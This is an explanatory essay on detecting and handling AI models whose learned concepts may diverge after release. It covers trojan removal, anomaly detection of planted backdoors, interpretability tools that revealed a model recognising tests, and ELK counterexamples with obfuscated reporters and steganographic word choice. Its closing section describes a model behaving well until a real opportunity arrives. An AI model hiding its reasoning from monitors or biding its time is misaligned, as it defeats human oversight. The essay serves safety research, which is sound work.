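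In each experiment, the team planted eight trojans (backdoors) in the model, then trained it further on clean data without the triggers. They compared latent attacks with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations.

Training an image classifier against latent attacks gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal pictures and resistance to the trojans. The same was true for 18 other kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Some ordinary adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable to those 18 kinds of attack.

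A second model learned to spot injuries in Redwood's story snippets. Its trojans were mislabelled sentences, such as one about people killed in an AI incident that was marked as containing no injuries. Latent attacks generally gave the best balance between normal accuracy and robustness, but other methods sometimes did better at the extremes of that tradeoff.

The results were mixed for Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each trojan made the model produce a fixed line of nonsense after a keyword. Latent attacks removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one collection of clean conversations, but worse with another collection and the same trojans. All three methods, even the random changes, sometimes entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense after the keyword.

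Casper and colleagues noticed the damage because they had planted the trojans and could test each keyword. A developer who didn't know the keywords could have made a trojan worse while seeing normal scores on everything else.

Choosing the layer poses a similar problem. The team picked one for each model after preliminary experiments, and found that attacking the wrong layer could give worse results than ordinary adversarial training. Without known failures to measure against, a developer has much less evidence for this choice.

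### Estimating failures from the weights

None of these methods measures how often a model will fail. Importance sampling, which tests failure-causing inputs more often than they naturally occur and corrects the estimate to compensate, still requires finding at least one such input. ARC is trying to calculate failure rates from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the network on any inputs.

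For example, suppose a single artificial neuron multiplies two inputs by weights of 3 and 4 and adds the results. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A total above 25 is therefore more than five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. A tester would need more than ten million random input pairs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

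The calculation gets harder in a network with several layers. After adding up its inputs, a neuron typically applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output no longer follows a bell curve, and the outputs of different neurons are related to each other.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describes a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages. The second describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and works through the network:

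1. At each layer, it uses the weights to calculate the cumulants of the neurons' totals.
2. It then uses an approximate formula to calculate how ReLU changes them.
3. After the last layer, the first cumulants give the network's average output.

Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but is more accurate in a wide enough network. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough permitted error, their best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers networks with random weights and polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU.

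In networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run because the team hadn't optimised the software. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The method had its clearest advantage on rare events. The team replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeded 3, so that the average output was a probability. They compared the method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took a similar amount of arithmetic. Once the probability fell below about one in 5,700, sampling did worse than guessing zero. The method had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities around one in 570,000, and it remained better than all the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

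These networks were untrained, and trained language models differ from them in several important ways. Training adds structure to the weights, which can make some of the higher cumulants important, and a method that works for random weights may leave those out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC says it is "a long way" from training leading models this way.

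The networks in the paper are also much simpler in design than transformers, and their inputs come from a bell curve with a known formula, whereas nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, adds that developers would need a mathematical definition of the behaviour they want, a problem ARC has spent very little time on.

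Parulekar and Liu's staged method already works on trained models, but only small ones. They traced some of their worst underestimates to rare activations that their fitted distribution did not reproduce.

Even a perfect calculation from the weights covers only the inputs that its source can produce. To cover failures triggered by news from 2030, developers would have to include that news in the source, at least as a distribution of possible inputs, though they wouldn't have to write the articles.

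### A wrong concept that inspection can't find

An inspector may also fail to recognise a wrong concept that is in the model. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get a reporter that would honestly report whether a diamond was in a vault. The wrong concept was the human simulator, which reports what people would conclude, and the right one was the direct translator, which reports what the predictor's calculations represent. *ELK prize results* describes proposals from the 197 entries, many of which relied on internal differences between the two reporters.

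Some entrants wanted to identify the simulator by looking for a model of human reasoning inside it. They could train another AI system to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. If this was easy, the reporter was probably simulating people, and the developers would penalise it.

ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose calculations are obfuscated, meaning deliberately scrambled so that they are hard to use for anything else. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest entries.

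Even training that favours simple programs could select the obfuscated simulator over the direct translator. For example, if a simulator took 1,000 lines of code and obfuscating it added another 500, the result would still be much shorter than a direct translator that took 10,000.

Other entrants tried to distinguish the reporters by the variables they used, as in the HappyFaces intervention. A simulator needs information about what the camera shows, while a translator needs information about what happened in the vault. One suggestion was to penalise a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations. ARC replied that working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator.

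These worst-case arguments don't show that ordinary training scrambles anything. The danger is greater when developers train against the inspection tool. If they penalise every reporter in which they detect a simulator, they will keep both the honest reporters and the simulators that the tool missed. Relaxed adversarial training has the same weakness, as does training a model to lower its estimated failure rate. Developers can reduce the danger by using some tools only for a final check after training. But if they repeatedly discard models that fail this check and train new ones, they are still selecting for models that pass it.

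ARC proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each new structure as it appears, before anything can hide it in the finished weights. The same ARC researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

### How reliable the tools are

Recent tools turn activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had internally identified a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output.

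The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. One of the ARC contest's most common proposals used a similar reward, and ARC pointed out that the first model could pass information to the second through its choice of words. For example, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is secure" could encode two different activations, even though people would take them to mean the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is true.

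Researchers can validate such tools only where they can find out the truth another way, so they often plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the tool finds it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, AI agents with access to the descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without them. Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise during ordinary training, just as a model's success on questions that can be checked may not carry over to those that can't.

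This matters most when a tool finds nothing. The developers described earlier put the odds at 9 to 1 that their model learned the intended concept, not one that switches in 2030. Suppose they know that a tool detects 90% of planted switches, and it raises a false alarm on 20% of good models, perhaps because those models use the date for harmless reasons. If the tool detects natural switches just as often, finding nothing raises the odds by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, to 72 to 1. A million ordinary tests before 2030 couldn't do that. But the developers don't know how often the tool detects switches that arise naturally. If it detects only 30% of them, the factor is 0.8 / 0.7, and the odds rise only to about 10 to 1.

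An alarm is more useful because testers can investigate it. If the tool points to a calculation that depends on the date, they can alter that calculation and see how the model's answers change. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability tools can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

Even the raw readings can be noisy. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, mostly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings, but also by filtering out spurious words. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), which covers monitoring more generally, warns that many of the techniques are new and that people don't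 yet understand their limits well.

Developers increasingly need tools for looking inside models anyway, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. His team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

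## Catching the difference after deployment begins

An input that nobody could produce before release may turn up afterwards. For example, news from 2030 will become available in January of that year, and a model whose behavior switches in 2030 will then begin to give different answers from one whose behavior doesn't. Anyone who compares the answers could quickly find a difference that earlier tests couldn't show. By then people will be relying on the model, so the discovery helps only if it comes before the wrong answers do serious harm.

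How much time there is depends partly on when people can know the right answer:

| When people know the right answer | Example | What a warning makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | How to behave when a prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 | Correcting the model the same day |
| Later | A forecast, made in 2030, of Japan's population in 2036 | Caution now and a correction in 2036 |
| Never | What inflation would have been with different interest rates | Caution only |

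A warning is possible in all three cases, because two candidates can visibly give different answers even when nobody knows which is right.

### Running the candidates side by side

Developers can get a warning by keeping several candidate concepts running after release. One produces the answers users see, the others process the same inputs without showing their outputs, and the system flags any input on which they differ. If the candidates are heads on a single network, trained to fit the same labels in different ways, running them all takes little extra computation. The system would then flag the first scowling face marked HAPPY that a user uploads, and a person could label it.

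Taylor's ten predictors worked like this, with each wrong answer eliminating a predictor. People are less consistent than that, so one surprising choice shouldn't rule out a model of how a person chooses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, allow for inconsistency. Their program imitates a human demonstrator as follows:

1. It gives every candidate model of the demonstrator a probability, and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts.
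2. It keeps the leading candidates, down to a cutoff.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one candidate predicts that a travel agent always picks a Michelin-starred restaurant for a certain client, and another predicts that she does so two-thirds of the time. The lowest probability that either candidate assigns is two-thirds for a starred restaurant and zero for an unstarred one. The program therefore picks a starred restaurant two-thirds of the time and asks the agent the rest of the time. It never takes an action to which a leading candidate assigns zero probability.

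Cohen and colleagues simulated such an agency with about half a million candidates and three clients, who would leave if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a client request, so the program asked for help on about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide.

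They also proved that the program asks less and less often, and that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the program in charge. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, but it doesn't require anyone to have seen the difficult inputs in advance. Two candidates that agree until 2030 keep their relative odds until then. If both are above the cutoff, the program will start asking when they diverge.

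Sometimes nobody is available to act instead, and the system has to decide whether an action is safe enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Suppose nine of ten equally credible members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so a 10% limit would allow the action even though the chance of harm is 50% if the tenth member is right. If the system uses the highest estimate instead, any action it allows is within the limit whichever member is right.

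A large committee will nearly always include a member that predicts disaster, so Bengio and colleagues also weigh plausibility. They multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory predicts a 0.1% chance of harm and another predicts 50%. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the first, the products are 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the estimate is 50% and the system refuses. If the odds are a million to one, the first theory has the larger product, so the estimate is 0.1% and the system goes ahead.

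This estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm once there is enough independent data from a fixed source, provided the true theory had some probability at the start. That guarantee does not cover the day of the switch, because data from before 2030 are not random draws from a source that includes 2030.

All these methods fail if the intended concept is missing from the set of candidates. Developers can't train heads to disagree on inputs they don't have, and they can write a rival by hand only if they have thought of it. If they haven't, every candidate may give the same wrong answer to the new input, so developers get no warning.

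Poor rivals cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If a silent head makes random mistakes on 1% of inputs, a service that handles a million inputs a day will get about 10,000 flags a day. If the concepts differ on one input in ten million, only about one flag every ten days will come from that difference. Reviewers who see that many false alarms will probably stop reading the flags carefully.

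### Asking for help

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, centres its general approach to unfamiliar situations on asking for help. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface is put into use and finds a vase in the way. Its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and it cannot work out which by reasoning about the training data. Plaut wants such a system to recognise that it is uncertain, ask a person, and do something harmless until the person replies.

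Getting a system to recognise this difference is hard, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fit the training data. By the end of training, the agent collects the coin about 95% of the time. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall.

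Plaut and his collaborators let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so against a baseline that asked for help at random at the start of some levels. The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than this baseline. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors usually have to catch. An ensemble also relies on disagreement among its members, and there is none if they have all learned to go right.

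Two simple methods did best. One asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing. With a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps asks 39% of the time, while one still playing after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the right-hand wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

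For language models, the group tried the even simpler method of telling the model that it could quit. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. A prompt listing four situations in which to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that they don't yet know how much of the gain came from the option to quit and how much from the mention of safety.

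### What the theorems on asking assume

A system that learns only by trying things can't learn safely if some mistakes are permanent, because any untried action might be wonderful or disastrous. A mentor who demonstrates the right action removes this obstacle, but having a mentor isn't enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

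The proof constructs a world in which small risks add up. The possible inputs form a line divided into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess on at least 900,000 inputs and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or about 1 in 77,000.

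The agent in this model never observes how risky its actions were. This is realistic, since a grid plan that had a 5% chance of causing a blackout but didn't cause one looks just like a safe plan. So when people learn the right answer late or never, a long record without accidents can hide a long series of bad decisions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved a more hopeful result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm with one extra check. Before acting, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If that situation isn't similar enough, it asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random occasionally, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. Over a long enough deployment, the agent earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would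 have, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. This holds even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody can reset the agent.

The result depends on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

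An action the mentor took in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent acts alone only within a small distance of a relevant demonstration, so this requirement limits the harm any one mistake can do.

The scheduling program shows how the assumption can fail. A request on 28 February 2096 looks almost identical to one on 28 February 2100, but "tomorrow is the 29th" is right only in 2096. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They reply that a good enough measure of distance would place spots just above and just below that size far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but it must calculate these distances perfectly. A tester with such a measure would already know which similar-looking inputs to worry about.

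The guarantee also requires a known and reasonably simple class of possible mentor policies, and its bounds are weak when situations have many features. With n features and T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

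These guarantees all compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor, even with help from AI assistants, approves plans that look impressive but don't work, an agent that asks at the right moments will still carry them out. The agent also has to ask questions the mentor can understand, which is easy with a picture of a face but may be very difficult if the candidates differ over an abstraction that people have no word for.

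Plaut acknowledges that there may be too few people to supervise every system, that they may respond too slowly, and that an agent with bad aims would avoid asking them. He presents the approach as part of training an agent to be cautious, not as a way of catching one that is already hiding something. To catch such an agent, something outside the model would have to decide when to call a person.

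### Answers produced in an unusual way

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, is one such outside check. It aims to detect when a model produces an answer through a different internal process than usual. Nobody has to understand either process or know the right answer. People supply a trusted set of inputs on which they believe the model works normally, and a detector flags new inputs that the model processes differently from the trusted ones.

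Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a standard test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Their detector fitted a bell curve to the readings of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the readings on a new question were from the centre of that curve. They tested the detector on hard questions because people may have trustworthy answers only to easy ones.

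A detector could pass this test just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose used 32 names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), half for each behaviour, and kept the names in the trusted set out of the final test. With one exception, detection got worse or failed to improve on the tasks they compared. They tried many detectors on two models and measured them with the ranking score from the tampering tests, on which guessing gets 0.5. The table shows the best average score on each model.

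| What the detector learned from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Trusted examples and unlabelled examples from the test | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The first row corresponds to catching a new kind of failure the first time it happens. The second corresponds to collecting cases during use and gradually detecting them better. The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but did about as well as guessing on city populations and sentiment, although the model had learned both behaviours on those tasks. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

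The detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. That is an advantage over comparing outputs, because a detector might flag a model for using the wrong rule before the rule produces a wrong answer.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reported much higher scores with a method that doesn't read activations. The method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and checks whether the changes that make a copy worse at the trusted examples also make it less likely to repeat the original model's answer to the new input. For example, the model's answers to two ordinary photographs of airplanes may both depend on its ability to recognise wings, so damaging that ability affects both answers. If the model calls a picture an airplane because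 of a hidden trigger, different weight changes affect that answer.

They tested language models with planted backdoors. One model misbehaved if a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.76 for the best of four older methods. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. The results are strong, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the anomalies were planted. Johnston and colleagues' tests show how much performance can vary between tasks.

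The method needs far more computing than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest starting with a detector that needs less computing and using theirs to confirm its alarms. Someone must also decide how unusual an answer has to be to raise an alarm. They mention a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs as one option. On a service with a million ordinary requests a day, that would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

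A more basic limitation is that the model may already use a wrong concept on trusted inputs. A HappyFaces classifier that reads the text does so on every trusted picture. It does the same on a scowling face marked HAPPY, so there is no anomaly to detect. Keenan and colleagues therefore require a trusted set on which people trust the model's mechanisms as well as its outputs. The approach is better suited to a model that does something new on the divergence input, such as Christiano's RSA-2048 model. Even then, an alarm may only mean that the input is new. The first patient eligible for a new cancer drug could set off the detector whichever concept the program had learned.

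### Acting so that no candidate does badly

If nobody can ever say which candidate is right, asking for help achieves little. The system can instead refuse to act or choose an action that is acceptable under every candidate. In CoinRun, an agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand wall could pick up the coin on its way to the wall.

Often the candidates compete for the same resources. Armstrong's example is a system trained on videos of happy people, whose goal might be to make people happy (R₁) or to make videos of happy people (R₂). He suggests that it could maximise a conservative blend, such as

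log R₁ + log R₂.

Suppose the system has ten units of effort, and each unit earns one unit of whichever reward it goes towards. If x units go to making people happy, the blend is log x + log(10 − x). Its slope is 1/x − 1/(10 − x), which is zero when x = 5.

| Effort on people | Effort on videos | log R₁ + log R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0 | Minus infinity |

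The best split is therefore five and five, while either goal alone would receive all ten units. The logarithm matters because it falls without limit as either reward approaches zero. Adding the rewards without logarithms gives 10 for every split, and the system would make only videos if they became even slightly easier to make. With the blend, the best split would still be five and five in that case, because multiplying a reward by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm.

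This protection puts half the effort into videos that perhaps nobody wants, and with 100 equally weighted candidates, the right one would get only a tenth of a unit. Developers who think one candidate is more likely can give it more weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best split is nine units for people and one for videos.

The blend also needs a sensible zero for each reward, since a negative number has no real logarithm. If zero means "no happier than before", the system will avoid any plan that leaves people worse off, but if zero means "as miserable as possible", it could make people considerably worse off in exchange for enough videos. The blend protects only the goals in the formula. If people wanted to live well and make their own choices, a blend of happiness and videos would not protect those choices. The blend also doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the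 diamond is still in the vault.

### Releasing in stages

When people can find out the right answers, developers can use the first few inputs of a new kind to prepare for the rest. For example, the program that recommends cancer treatments may have learned only to repeat what oncologists recommended up to 2026. When a cure arrives, a hospital could have the program advise on ten eligible patients while doctors make every decision. If it recommends the old treatment for all ten, the doctors will see that it is repeating old recommendations, and developers can retrain it on the doctors' decisions before it advises on the next hundred patients.

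Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a related formal approach that needs no mentor. At each step, their agent either acts or abstains, and it learns the value of acting only if it acts. They assume that acting is worthwhile in fully familiar situations and that its value can't change suddenly as situations become less familiar. The agent explores within a limited distance of the familiar and stops acting wherever the results are bad. Beyond that distance it always abstains, even though acting there might have been fine. The limit is larger for longer planned deployments, because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns.

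The agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy provably shrinks towards zero over a long deployment. The proof assumes that each situation is an independent draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a world that changes in 2030. The guarantee also concerns total reward, so later gains can make up for early losses.

A release has to grow more slowly when the program's answers take a long time to check. Suppose a program answers 1,000 questions of a new kind in its first week, the number doubles every week, and each answer takes six weeks to check. The program will have given 63,000 answers by the end of the sixth week, before anyone has had time to act on the first result. To learn from one stage before starting the next, developers must wait at least as long as it takes to check the answers, which could be years for a forecast about 2036.

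Staged deployment also works only if people can reverse or absorb the early mistakes. A doctor can overrule a bad recommendation, and a company can refund a wrong charge. But if the first error releases a pathogen or, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, gives a model power that people can't take back, there is no second stage.

Early inputs may also be a poor guide to later ones if someone chooses when the dangerous input arrives. A person who secretly had the factors of RSA-2048 would have no reason to use them on a trial with ten users, and could wait until the model was running a bank. A model waiting for a real opportunity could also behave well through every stage that didn't offer one. A person or an independent safeguard therefore has to be able to block irreversible actions before they happen, even when all the candidates agree and no detector has raised an alarm.
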